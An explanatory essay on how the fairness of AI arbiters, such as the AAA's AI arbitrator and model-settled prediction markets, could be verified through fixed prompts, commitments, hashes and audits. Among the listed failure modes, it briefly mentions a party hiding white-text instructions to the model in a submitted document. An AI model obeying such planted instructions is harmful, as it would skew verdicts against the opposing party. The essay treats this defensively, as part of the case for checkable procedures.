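# AI Arbiters Whose Fairness Can Be Checked

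## What it means for an arbiter's fairness to be checkable

An AI arbiter is an AI system that decides a dispute, or drafts the decision for a person to sign. Its fairness is checkable if the people it judges, or someone acting for them, can find out whether it treated them fairly without taking its operator's word for it.

Such arbiters are already in commercial use. The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit that administers private dispute resolution, announced one in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (November 2025). It handles two-party construction disputes that need no hearing, and both parties must agree to use it. The software analyses the documents and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. The law firm Akin Gump reports in *International Arbitration* (2026) that the Association trained the system on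 more than 1,500 past awards and expects a decision in 30 to 45 days, compared with 60 to 75 for a similar case without it.

### A dispute over $40,000

Suppose a builder has finished an extension to a house and wants the last $40,000 of the price. The client refuses to pay because the roof leaks, and the builder blames a gutter that the client's plumber installed. Their contract sends the dispute to an arbiter built on a language model, an AI system that takes in text and writes text in reply. The builder and the client are the parties. The operator is the organisation that runs the arbiter and could tamper with it. The operator earns a fee on each case. The builder names the operator in every contract, while the client will probably never need an arbiter again.

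An auditor is someone, other than the operator, who checks the arbiter on behalf of the parties or the public. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), a paper on testing language models for unequal treatment of groups, gives as examples a state regulator, a consulting firm and a group of users.

Human arbitration offers some evidence of how strong an operator's interest in pleasing the builder can be, though that interest does not prove that the operator cheats. In disputes between American brokerage firms and their customers, each side strikes names from a random list of arbitrators, who earn money only if chosen. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) studied roughly 5,000 of these disputes and found that industry-friendly arbitrators were 50 percent more likely to be picked than consumer-friendly ones, because the firms knew better whom to strike.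 Using a model fitted to the data, the paper estimated that choosing arbitrators without the parties' input would raise the average award by $60,000. About 40 percent of that difference came from arbitrators competing for work, which makes the whole pool friendlier to the firms, so even a well-informed customer cannot avoid it. These estimates concern human arbitrators in one industry, and their size may not carry over to software, but an operator competing for a place in builders' contracts has much the same incentive.

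### Weights, prompts, seeds and hashes

A language model's output depends mainly on its weights, its prompt and a seed. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training has left in the model. They determine how it responds to any text, and they stay the same from case to case unless someone retrains or replaces the model. The prompt is the text the model is given, which here includes the operator's standing instructions, the contract, and whatever the builder and the client submitted. The model writes its answer in small pieces. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The seed is the number that fixes the random draws.

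Engineers call such a run inference. In symbols,

verdict = M(w, p, s),

where w stands for the weights, p for the prompt, s for the seed and M for the software that carries out the run. The same three inputs should give the same verdict every time, although differences between machines can upset this in practice. A change to any of them may change the verdict, and the operator ordinarily controls all three. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) draws a legal consequence: once a court relies on a model's output, the prompt becomes evidence that the other side may demand to see, and the choice of model is open to challenge like an expert witness's choice of instrument.

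A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a public formula computes from a file of any length. Changing a single comma in the file produces a very different hash, and if the formula is sound, nobody can in practice find two files with the same hash. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) uses hashes in a design for public agencies that score grant proposals with the help of language models. The agency records one hash of the proposal as it arrived and another of the cleaned-up text that goes into the model. An applicant who kept the original file can compute the first hash and compare it with the agency's record. The client could do the same with photographs of the roof. A match would show that the operator had recorded the right file, but not that the photographs affected the verdict.

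### Being fair, claiming to be fair, and being checkable

Discussions of AI arbiters easily confuse three claims: the arbiter is fair, its operator says it is fair, and a party can find out whether it is fair. Any one of them can be true while the other two are false.

An operator can easily claim that its arbiter is fair. The National Arbitration Forum, a Minnesota company that handled more than 214,000 debt-collection claims in 2006, presented itself to consumers as impartial. In July 2009 the state's attorney general, Lori Swanson, sued it for hiding financial ties to credit card companies and collection agencies. The company denied the accusations but agreed within a week to leave consumer arbitration, citing its legal costs, as MPR News reported in *'Neutral' credit dispute arbitrator to cease operations* (2009). A debtor with a single case before the Forum had little way to tell whether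 Swanson or the company was right.

On its *AI Arbitrator* page, the American Arbitration Association explains how the process stays fair by citing its ethical rules, its century-old reputation and oversight by its own AI Governance Committee. Aceris Law, a law firm, judged that such assurances rest "largely on institutional confidence rather than independent scrutiny". The parties can correct the summaries of their submissions, and they know which human arbitrator will sign the award. But they see neither the software's analysis of the key issues nor its draft award, so they cannot tell how much the human changed. This can matter legally, since a Canadian decision set aside an award because of overreliance on AI. In *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, Law360 asked how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no glaring errors.

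Three imaginary arbiters help to distinguish the claims. The simplest is a coin, which the operator tosses for the $40,000 while both parties watch. Everyone can verify the toss, and it is impartial in Bernard Gert's sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) adopts, because which member of the group gains or loses has no influence on the choice. But if the plumber's gutter caused the leak, the builder has earned the whole sum, and the coin gives only an even chance of getting it. *Impartiality* gives a similar example, in which a parent has promised an heirloom to one of two sons and then tosses a coin for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* explains that a toss is a fair way to decide which team kicks off because neither team has a claim to go first, but parties to a contract do have claims to what is being decided.

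"Fair" therefore has to cover more than one property. In arbitration, impartiality means that the decision does not depend on who the parties are, except where the rules make that relevant. If the contract requires the builder to prove that the work is complete, an arbiter that applies the clause treats the two sides differently but is still impartial. Procedural fairness concerns how the arbiter reaches its decision, including whether each side had time and opportunity to answer the other. Outcome fairness concerns whether the money was awarded as the contract and the facts require. A decision can be fair in one of these last two ways and not the other. An arbiter might ignore the client's photographs and still reach the right result, or hear both sides carefully and reach the wrong one because it misread a date.

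Outcome fairness is the hardest of these to check. Arbitration resembles what John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice, in which a right answer exists independently of the procedure, and the procedure is likely but not certain to reach it. To test the outcome directly, someone would have to decide the case again, and more reliably than the arbiter did. Most checks therefore examine the procedure, or impartiality across many cases.

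Suppose an honest judge, working in private, replaces the coin. The judge reads everything, favours nobody and usually gets the answer right, but gives no reasons and keeps no record. This arbiter is fair, but the client who loses cannot know it, because a judge in the builder's pay could have sent the same one-line verdict.

The last of the three is a biased model that the operator runs exactly as announced. The operator published its instructions, used the model it named, ran the case once and kept an accurate record, and the client can confirm every step. But the model still leans towards builders, perhaps because it learned from old awards that did. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) calls what the client has confirmed "procedural regularity", meaning that the operator decided the case under announced rules that it applies consistently to everyone. The paper adds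 that this does not make the rules good. Bicakci gives the same warning about the grant-scoring design, which can show that the approved model processed the unaltered proposal but not that it scored the proposal well.

### Who does the checking

The client has a strong motive to check, knows the facts of the case and can compare the record with what they sent in. But Kroll and colleagues point out that people who audit only their own decisions will miss two kinds of problem. One is a departure from the rules in their own favour. If the operator broke the rules to help the builder, the builder has no reason to report it. The other is any problem that appears only across cases, such as discrimination. An arbiter that wrongly sided with builders in one close case out of ten would look normal to nearly every client.

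An auditor can examine many cases together. Swanson did something similar in 2009 by citing a study from the advocacy group Public Citizen. According to the ABA Journal's *Minn. AG Sues Credit Card Arbitration Company, Claims Hidden Industry Ties*, the study found that businesses had won 94 percent of 19,000 cases before the Forum's arbitrators. No debtor could have seen that pattern from their own case. But the figure does not prove bias, since creditors may mostly pursue people who do owe the money. To tell bias from strong claims, an auditor would need to know how someone else decided similar cases, or how the same arbiter decides when only the names change.

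Auditors can also examine material that the parties should perhaps not have. In Bicakci's design, the model and the scoring guide are hidden from applicants, who could otherwise tailor their proposals to the model, but an independent auditor or appeal board can verify which versions the agency used. A builder with many disputes could likewise study a published arbiter and tailor its arguments to it, with far more practice than any client. If the arbiter is kept secret, however, the client must trust the auditor, and the auditor must be sure of examining the arbiter that was actually used. Kroll observed in the talk *Accountable Algorithms* that an overseer often has little assurance that the rules an operator hands over match the decisions it made about actual people. Evidence that can convince the public avoids both problems, where the operator can release it without exposing private or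 sensitive material.

### Five ways the process can go wrong

In the builder's case, at least five different things could make the process unfair.

1. **The operator uses a different model or prompt.** It announces one model with neutral instructions and runs another, or adds a line telling the model to resolve doubts in favour of contractors. This can also happen by mistake, through a faulty configuration. A party can cause it too, by hiding instructions to the model in white text inside a submitted document. The client needs evidence that ties the announced files to this particular verdict. Where the model is secret, that may take a proof of inference, a cryptographic proof that a given model produced a given output.

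2. **The operator reruns the case until it gets the verdict it wants.** Suppose that on these papers the model would find for the builder in 30 percent of runs. With five different seeds, the chance of at least one such verdict is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent; with ten it is about 97 percent. A proof that the right model wrote the verdict would not expose the trick, because every run was genuine. The client needs to know that the operator fixed the seed and the prompt before it could see their effect. A commitment, a published value that fixes a hidden message, can supply that.

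3. **Someone alters the record.** An insider rewrites the reasons, or swaps a photograph after the client complains. Against this the parties need a record in which later changes leave traces. Such a record protects only what has already gone into it, so Bicakci has the protected hardware that runs the model sign each output before any other software can touch it.

4. **One side gets a worse procedure.** The builder has three weeks to reply and the client three days, or the operator's software cuts off the client's long submission halfway. The model may then judge impartially between a full case and a mutilated one. The relevant evidence is a complete account of what each side could submit, see and answer, and when, set against the rules that promised equal treatment.

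5. **The model is biased though honestly run.** Bicakci cites work by Sandström and Thelwall, who compared language-model scores with those of human reviewers and found systematic biases linked to a proposal's framing, its length and signals about the applicant's institution. A polished submission from a construction firm might enjoy a similar advantage over a homeowner's letter. The record of one case, however complete, will seldom reveal this. It takes tests over many cases, for instance with the parties' names exchanged.

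Each of these failures calls for different evidence, and evidence that helps rule out one may be useless for ruling out another. The order of checking also matters. Kroll and colleagues note that examining an algorithm's properties is fruitless without first establishing that it made the decision. If an auditor found no bias in a model across ten thousand test cases, but the operator had sent the $40,000 dispute to another model, that finding would not help the client.

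## What makes a procedure fair, and which parts can be checked

Nobody can easily recheck the arbiter's decisions, so the builder and the client will mostly have to check its procedure, and for that they need some idea of what makes a procedure fair. Courts have developed two maxims about this. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, but mainly by asking which procedures people regard as fair, and an unfair procedure can seem fair.

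### Two maxims from the courts

The older maxim is that no one may judge their own cause. In *Dr Bonham's Case* (1610), the London College of Physicians had fined and jailed Thomas Bonham for practising without its licence. Edward Coke, the chief justice, objected that the College kept half of such fines and was therefore both judge and party. Nobody has to prove that the interest swayed the decision. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a ruling by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, because he owned shares in the canal company that had won, even though the Lords accepted that the shares had not influenced him.

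The other maxim, that justice must be seen to be done, comes from *R v Sussex Justices* (1924). Magistrates had convicted a motorcyclist named McCarthy of dangerous driving after a collision. When they withdrew to consider their verdict, their acting clerk went with them in case they needed advice on the law. The clerk's firm of solicitors represented the other side in a claim for damages against McCarthy over the same collision. The magistrates swore that they had not consulted the clerk and he had not mentioned the case. The High Court accepted this but quashed the conviction. Lord Hewart, the chief justice, wrote that justice "should manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done".

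McCarthy could not see into the room, so he could not test what the magistrates swore. The court ruled that someone with the clerk's interest should not have been there. An operator that depends on the builder for repeat business is in much the same position, and its promise that the business never affects a verdict resembles the magistrates' oath. But the clerk could have stayed outside, while somebody has to run the software. If the parties cannot find an operator with no interest in the result, they need a way to check how the software reached its verdict.

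### Being heard

John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, began the modern research on procedural fairness with *Procedural Justice* (1975). In one of their experiments, students competed in a business game, and some were then tried for spying on their rivals. In some trials each side had its own advocate, while in others a single investigator presented the evidence for both. The students thought the trials with advocates were fairer, whether they won or lost.

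In *A Theory of Procedure* (1978), Thibaut and Walker explained such results by separating two kinds of control. Process control is control over the information the decision will rest on, and decision control is the power to decide the outcome. For disputes over who should get what, they recommended leaving process control with the parties and giving decision control to a neutral third party. A language-model arbiter can upset that division. If it condenses the client's letter and twenty photographs into one paragraph, it has taken over some of the client's control of the evidence.

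Thibaut and Walker assumed that people want process control because it helps them get a good result. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). An experimenter set a target for how many class timetables students had to draw up. One group gave its views before the target was set, another gave them afterwards, when they could no longer change anything, and a third had no say. The students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest. But those who spoke too late still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did, so hope of a better result cannot be the whole explanation.

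Tom Tyler, another psychologist, argued that people judge whether an authority respects them and deserves trust by how it treats them. His paper *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988) analysed interviews with 652 people in Chicago who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. When they judged whether a procedure was fair, what mattered most was how hard they thought the officials had tried to be fair. Honesty, a chance to state their case and a chance to correct errors also mattered. If Tyler is right, a client who loses the $40,000 may accept the ruling because the arbiter evidently took the case seriously.

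In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked members of the public to rate the fairness of imagined court cases. People rated human judges as fairer than AI judges, but a hearing and an understandable decision narrowed the gap, and in some versions the AI court was rated no less fair. The preference for humans came more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about being heard.

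More recent experiments compare the decisions of human and AI judges. *Judge AI* (2025), by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to American federal judges. The experiment varied whether precedent supported the lower court and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. Precedent strongly affected the model and sympathy did not, while the human judges had shown the opposite pattern. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), also by Posner and Saran, repeated the exercise with a car-accident case and GPT-5. The model reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52 percent of the time for the judges. These results are impressive evidence of impartiality towards sympathetic litigants, but each comes from a single invented case to which the researchers knew the answer. They do not show how a model would treat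 a polished contractor and an unpractised homeowner.

### A procedure can feel fair and not be

An operator could use this research to make an unfair arbiter feel fair. In the timetable experiment, even a pointless chance to speak raised people's ratings. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005), Robert MacCoun's review of the field, calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword because authorities can use it to win acceptance for bad outcomes. The client is especially exposed because the client sees only one case. Kees van den Bos and colleagues found in 1997 that having a say affected people's view of their own result mainly when they did not know what others had received.

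The American Arbitration Association designed its AI arbiter to make parties feel heard and understood. Bridget McCormack, then the association's president, said in its podcast *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution* that people who feel this way will accept outcomes that go against them and still trust the system more. The software therefore restates each party's claims, evidence and legal arguments, and asks, "Did I get it right?"

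That isn't dishonest, and the question can catch real mistakes. But suppose the operator in the builder's case copied the screen and also added a secret instruction to favour contractors. The client would see the same accurate summary and feel just as well understood. Tyler found in 1987 that a chance to speak does little good unless people believe the authority considered what they said. This protects the client against a careless sham, but not against one convincing enough to produce that belief.

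The reply to this objection is to separate perceived fairness, which is how the procedure seems to the people in it, from verified fairness, for which someone holds evidence that an unfair procedure would probably not have produced. Probability theory makes the difference exact. If E is a piece of evidence, then

odds of honesty after E = odds before E × P(E | honest) / P(E | cheating).

An honest operator and a cheating one would both show the client an accurate summary, so the fraction is close to 1 and the summary should hardly change the client's odds on whether there was a secret instruction. Suppose an auditor examines a record of the instructions given to the model. An honest operator would nearly always have a clean record, while a cheating one would have only a 1 in 100 chance of producing one. The fraction is then about 100, so a client who began with even odds should end at roughly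 100 to 1 that the operator is honest.

Surveys of users measure perceived fairness or a related attitude such as trust. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a study with the legal research company Jus Mundi, found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it considerably more than those who do not. Experience may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted AI may use it more. Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator*, a law firm's analysis, argues that the case for expanding the Association's service becomes straightforward if the service delivers its savings and "users report comfort with quality and fairness". A biased arbiter could pass that test if nobody noticed the bias. Perceived fairness still matters because people may refuse to use a sound procedure they distrust, but it cannot replace evidence that the procedure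 is fair.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

Since the launch, the American Arbitration Association has extended its service from construction to commercial disputes, but the service still has no procedure for live witnesses or for disputes with more than two parties.

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant pays $2,500 and files, and the other side then responds. The software picks the human arbitrator from the Association's roster. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties to comment on the summaries.

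If the client declines to use the software, the claimant gets the fee back, and the dispute goes to ordinary arbitration at the Association if the contract provides for it. But parties can also agree in advance to use the software, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) notes. A builder might therefore require it in a standard contract that few clients read closely. Horton's *Forced Robot Arbitration* (2024) argues that AI adjudication is more likely to flourish in this kind of imposed arbitration than in the courts. The concern will grow if the service expands to consumer and employment disputes, as the Association expects, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

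Few results have been published. Quinn Emanuel reported that as of March 2026 the system had produced no awards, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association now cites "early results" of 20 to 25 percent faster resolution and savings of at least 35 percent. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing. The Association also estimates a fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, which is a reduction of about 44 percent at the midpoints and doesn't match the 20 to 25 percent figure. The Association's pages presenting the service give no figures for accuracy, how often claimants win, or how often the human changes the draft.

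### Leventhal's six rules and the evidence for each

In *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* (1980), the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules that people use to judge whether a procedure is fair. He expected people to weigh the rules differently depending on the situation. The rules can also serve as a checklist of what a party should try to verify.

Consistency means using the same procedure for everyone and over time. The client can check some of it by comparing the deadlines each side received with the published ones. In the American Arbitration Association's process, each side has ten business days for each main submission and may ask for one five-day extension per submission. The client can also check the published rules for imbalances. Under the Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), a client who counterclaimed for water damage had no right to answer the builder's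 reply to that counterclaim. The February 2026 version added that right.

The software's consistency is harder to check. The rules in force on the filing date govern a case, but they do not fix the software version in the same way, and the Association's release notes have reached version 1.6. To check procedural regularity, an auditor would need a record of the release, instructions and settings behind every award.

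Bias suppression means keeping self-interest and fixed preconceptions out of the decision. Self-interest often shows up in documents, such as fee agreements, ownership records and the number of cases each customer brings. The human arbitrator in the Association's process must disclose any interest in the outcome and any relationship with a party, and the Association replaces the arbitrator if a party objects on those grounds. The software selects the arbitrator, so parties do not strike names from a list. Brokerage firms gained their advantage by striking names in the disputes that Egan, Matvos and Seru studied. However, the rules do not explain how the software chooses, and a builder with many cases might learn which arbitrators are worth objecting to.

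Biases in the model itself leave no such record. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, points out that past awards are often confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the training set over-represents certain industries or types of dispute, and that a model may reproduce whatever tendencies those awards contain. The American Arbitration Association says it evaluates the system for potential bias. Clients could trust that evaluation more if the Association published its tests and results, or let an auditor repeat the tests.

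The third rule, accuracy, requires a decision to rest on good information and informed opinion. The information is easier to check. The client knows what the photographs show and will notice if the summary leaves out the gutter, so the Association's validation step gives real evidence of accuracy, whatever its effect on how the client feels. It gives no evidence about the reasoning, because neither party sees the software's analysis of the issues. An auditor could test the reasoning by submitting invented disputes whose answers experts agree on and counting the errors. That would give an error rate, but it wouldn't show whether this client's case was one of the errors, and it couldn't cover close cases, on which experts would disagree. The American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator*, an article in favour of the service, answers "I do not know" to the question of whether AI can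 already decide any type of arbitration.

A procedure is correctable if it has a way to change a wrong decision, which is easy to check by reading the rules. Under the Association's rules, a party has ten business days to ask for corrections, but only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. Whether a way to challenge decisions works in practice depends on how many challenges succeed compared with how many should have.

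Leventhal's rule of representativeness is that every stage should reflect the concerns and values of the groups it affects. An operator could disclose who wrote the rules and whose disputes went into the training data. The Association has said that experienced arbitrators contributed directly to training. But most of this rule is hard to check, because a list of contributors does not show how much influence each had, and there is no agreed measure of how much weight homeowners should have relative to builders.

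The last criterion, ethicality, means that the procedure fits people's basic moral values. Part of it can be checked, because an investigator may find traces of bribery, deception or misuse of private data. But logs and tests can't resolve a client's objection that only a person should judge a person.

### The human who signs

The Association's case for fairness rests largely on the human arbitrator. On its website, it says the AI "does not make case decisions on its own". Under the rules, however, both parties consent to the software making a "preliminary decision" that the human reviews, revises as needed and finalises. The two statements are compatible if the human really reconsiders the case. Gorer doubts that this will always happen, citing research on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. An arbitrator who starts from a finished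 draft may end up checking it for mistakes instead of deciding the dispute.

The client would have trouble finding out, because the signed award looks the same whether the arbitrator spent two days on the file or ten minutes. Under the American Arbitration Association's rules, a party may buy copies of case documents, except those the Association deems privileged or confidential, but may not call the arbitrator or the staff to testify. A court might not help either. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, which did not involve the AI arbitrator, a claimant accused one of the Association's human arbitrators of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute. Bloomberg Government reports that a federal court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. David Horton, the law professor who wrote *Forced Robot Arbitration*, told the same outlet that courts generally cannot examine arbitrators' reasoning.

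This strengthens Aceris Law's criticism that the Association's assurances depend on confidence in the institution. A long reputation is some evidence, because the organisation could lose it. But that risk deters failures only if outsiders could discover them, and a reputation earned by human arbitrators does not show how those arbitrators behave when they receive a draft from software.

The Association could release the draft alongside the signed award, so that the client could see what the arbitrator had changed. It could also publish how often arbitrators alter the result. A low rate could mean either that the drafts are good or that the arbitrators defer to them. To tell the two apart, an auditor could plant errors in the drafts of test cases, give those drafts to arbitrators from the same roster under the same five-day deadline, and count how many of the errors they catch. If the software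 got the result wrong in 10 percent of drafts and arbitrators missed 40 percent of such errors, about 4 percent of the signed awards would still be wrong, even if the arbitrators introduced no mistakes of their own.

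## Publishing and fixing the rules in advance

Suppose the operator in the $40,000 dispute promises to decide every case under the same rules. To test that promise, the client has to know what the rules are and when the operator settled on them. Kroll and colleagues define procedural regularity by four guarantees that make this test possible. The operator applies the same policy in every decision. It fully specifies and reliably records the policy before it knows whom the policy will affect. The policy and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision. No interested party controls any random choice a decision requires.

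Recording the policy early stops the operator from shaping it around one person. A rule can target someone without naming them. Kroll and colleagues imagine a tax-audit formula that gives extra weight to one postcode, one gender and one month of birth. So few taxpayers may fit all three that the formula effectively singles out one person. An operator that had already read the client's letter could do something similar with a general-sounding instruction about leaks beside gutters that another tradesman installed.

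### Published, fixed and determinate rules

A rule is published if the parties can read it, fixed if nobody can change it after an agreed moment, and determinate if someone who knows the rule and the facts can predict the result. Legal philosophers have long argued that laws should have these properties. Lon Fuller's eight principles, as Jeremy Waldron lists them, include publicity, stability and intelligibility.

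An operator can supply one of these properties without the others. A secret, permanent instruction to rule for the builder in every case would be fixed and determinate but not published. Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, had a rule that was published but not fixed. Its traders had bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale only on 1 June. That day Polymarket added a note to the market's page stating that confirmation after the deadline did not count.

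Polymarket sends disputed results to a vote among holders of the digital token UMA. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), 98.6 percent of the voting power backed "No". One trader, who claimed to have lost $500,000, argued that Polymarket had changed the rules and left the voters no choice, since they had to follow the rules as written. The research firm Galaxy called on prediction markets to lock their criteria when they list a contract. Polymarket's note about the rules may have clarified the original rule rather than changed it, but traders could not have read the note before they bet.

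### Why publishing the source code is not enough

Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing an automated rule's source code, the instructions that programmers wrote, is neither sufficient nor necessary for showing that a process is fair.

Publishing the code is not enough, partly because people who read code miss things. Heartbleed, a security flaw that endangered most internet users, came from a common programming error in code that anyone could inspect. It went unnoticed for two years, and even the best commercial tools for finding such errors missed it. Code can also behave differently depending on the time of day or what other software is installed on the machine. Reading the code helps even less with machine learning, because the code contains only the method for learning the rule from data.

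Testing has a different weakness, which is that it shows an auditor only how the program handles the inputs tried. The program may treat a slightly different input in another way. Kroll and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which establishes that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, and for a language model the more pressing obstacle is the number of possible inputs. If a model distinguishes 100,000 different pieces of text, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of a thousand pieces. An auditor could test the model on ten million invented disputes without ever trying the odd phrase that makes it favour one builder.

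An operator can prove some things about a secret rule without releasing the code. It can publish a commitment to the rule beforehand and later show that it applied the committed rule to everyone.

Kroll and colleagues recommend that engineers design software for such checks from the start and prove invariants, which are facts about a program that hold whatever input it receives. Nobody can yet write an invariant for "judges building disputes well". But much of an arbiter is ordinary software around the model, and an engineer might prove that this software gives both sides the same number of days to reply and never cuts off a submission.

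### What the rule is when a language model decides

In a language-model arbiter, the rule has at least four parts: the weights, the operator's full standing instructions, the sources the model may consult, and the settings that control how the software samples an answer. Together, these determine the verdict for a given case file and random seed. An operator that publishes only three of them can still change the rule by changing the fourth.

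The model's weights matter most when the contract and the instructions don't settle a question. Suppose the contract requires a "workmanlike" roof and the model's instructions are to apply the contract. Neither text specifies how much leaking is too much, so the answer depends on the weights. An operator could therefore change which roofs count as defective by switching to a newer model, without changing any of the published text.

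Small changes to the instructions can matter as much. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models on the ordinary meaning of legal language, using questions with two possible answers, and found throughout that rewording could change the answer. An operator could exploit this. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) warns that lawyers and judges may search for a prompt that yields the answer they want, much as they already pick a convenient dictionary. If the operator fixes the prompt before the roof leaks, it can't tailor the wording to this case, although it can still choose wording that favors builders in general.

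The choice of permitted sources can by itself decide a case. One prediction market paid out according to when the US Office of Personnel Management's website showed that a government shutdown had ended. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the office did not update its site until the 13th, and traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. In the builder's case, a model with access to local weather records might blame a storm that neither side had mentioned.

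The best-known sampling setting is the temperature, T. The model gives each possible next piece of text a score z, and the software makes that piece's probability proportional to e^(z/T). Suppose the verdict depends on one word, and at T = 1 the model would write "client" 60 percent of the time and "builder" 40 percent. The odds for the client are then 1.5^(1/T) to 1, so lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises the client's chance to 69 percent, and the builder's chance approaches zero as T does. Rerunning the case and taking the majority verdict also changes the odds. At T = 1, the builder would win a majority of five runs about 32 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a single run.

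Even with all four parts fixed, the rule may still give different answers to the same question. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) drew 500 hard questions from American court decisions in which the judges had split over who should win. It put each question to each model 20 times in identical words at temperature zero, which should in theory remove all randomness. Claude 3.5 still changed the winner at least once on 10.6 percent of the questions, and Gemini 1.5 did so on 50.4 percent. Newer models have replaced both, and the paper deliberately chose hard questions, but cases that reach an arbiter are often hard too.

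### Hall's proposal for prediction markets

In *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* (a16z crypto, January 2026), Stanford political economist Andrew Hall proposes fixing the rule in this way for prediction markets. The publisher is the cryptocurrency arm of a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain companies, and Hall works with its research lab and advises blockchain projects. These interests are a reason to examine his argument closely, but they do not refute it.

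Hall's premise is that traders need to know before they bet exactly how a contract will settle. The Strategy dispute supports this, and the same is true for anyone signing a building contract. Hall adds that the people who now settle disputes may have money on the result, since UMA holders can vote on contracts they have bet on. He argues that this undermines trust even when they vote fairly.

A language model, by contrast, owns no tokens and cannot take a bribe, but the person who chooses it and writes its prompt may have a stake. Hall proposes that whoever creates a contract name the exact model, by its dated version, and the exact prompt when they create it, and commit both to a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly. Traders can then inspect the model, the prompt and the permitted sources, and stay out if they dislike them. At settlement, the named model runs with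 the named prompt, and its output determines who gets paid.

The argument depends largely on people being free to stay out, and they are less free to do so outside a betting site. A trader can skip one contract among thousands, while a client may have to accept the builder's standard arbitration clause to get the work done. The client also has less practice than the builder in using what the operator discloses.

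Hall's last premise is that traders can allow for a model's known failings when they decide what to pay. "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable," he writes. He concedes that models will misread articles, that someone might plant stories in the sources, and that an attacker with enough time and money could try to corrupt the training data. He suggests starting with low-stakes contracts and having people decide which models to trust and how to handle obviously wrong answers. But if people may overrule the model after the event, someone must decide which answers are obviously wrong, and traders would also need to know that rule in advance.

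Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* accepts most of the plan but objects that a losing trader could rerun the same model on the same prompt and get the opposite answer. Locking the model and prompt therefore achieves little unless others can reproduce the run.

### The Venezuelan election and Zelensky's suit

Two of Hall's examples show what a fixed rule can and cannot settle. In July 2024 Polymarket traders bet on Venezuela's presidential election. The market's primary source was official information from Venezuela, but its rule added that "a consensus of credible reporting will also suffice". GZERO Media's *Who actually won in Venezuela?* reported that the electoral council, an ally of President Nicolás Maduro, declared him the winner with about 51 percent of the vote. The opposition and several world leaders rejected the count. Traders put the chance of a Maduro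 payout at 75 percent on 2 August and 57 percent on 5 August. The next day Polymarket settled the market, by then worth $6.15 million, in favour of his opponent, Edmundo González.

Those prices show that traders could not predict the ruling even after they knew the main facts. Better drafting would have helped. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* (2024) points out that a rival site, Manifold, had promised to pay out based on whom the electoral council declared the winner, which left little to argue about. But because that rule relied on an official announcement, a government that falsified the count could also control the payout.

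Before placing a bet, traders could have asked a locked model how it would rule if the council named one winner and most credible reports named another. The model's answer, which token holders could not have provided, would have exposed the ambiguity while there was still time to rewrite the rule. This works only for situations that somebody thinks to test, though a disputed Venezuelan count was easy to foresee.

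The other market depended on the meaning of "suit". Traders bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would appear in a suit in a photo or video taken between 22 May and 30 June 2025. On 24 June he came to a NATO event in a dark jacket and trousers that seemed to be made of the same cloth. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* (2025) quotes a BBC update that called the outfit a "black suit". A community-run Polymarket account also posted that Zelensky had worn a suit, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*. Other traders objected that he wore no tie and that the outfit was not a proper matching set. The market first resolved to "Yes", but token holders disputed this, and the final ruling was "No". Traders accused the voters of manipulation, which UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied.

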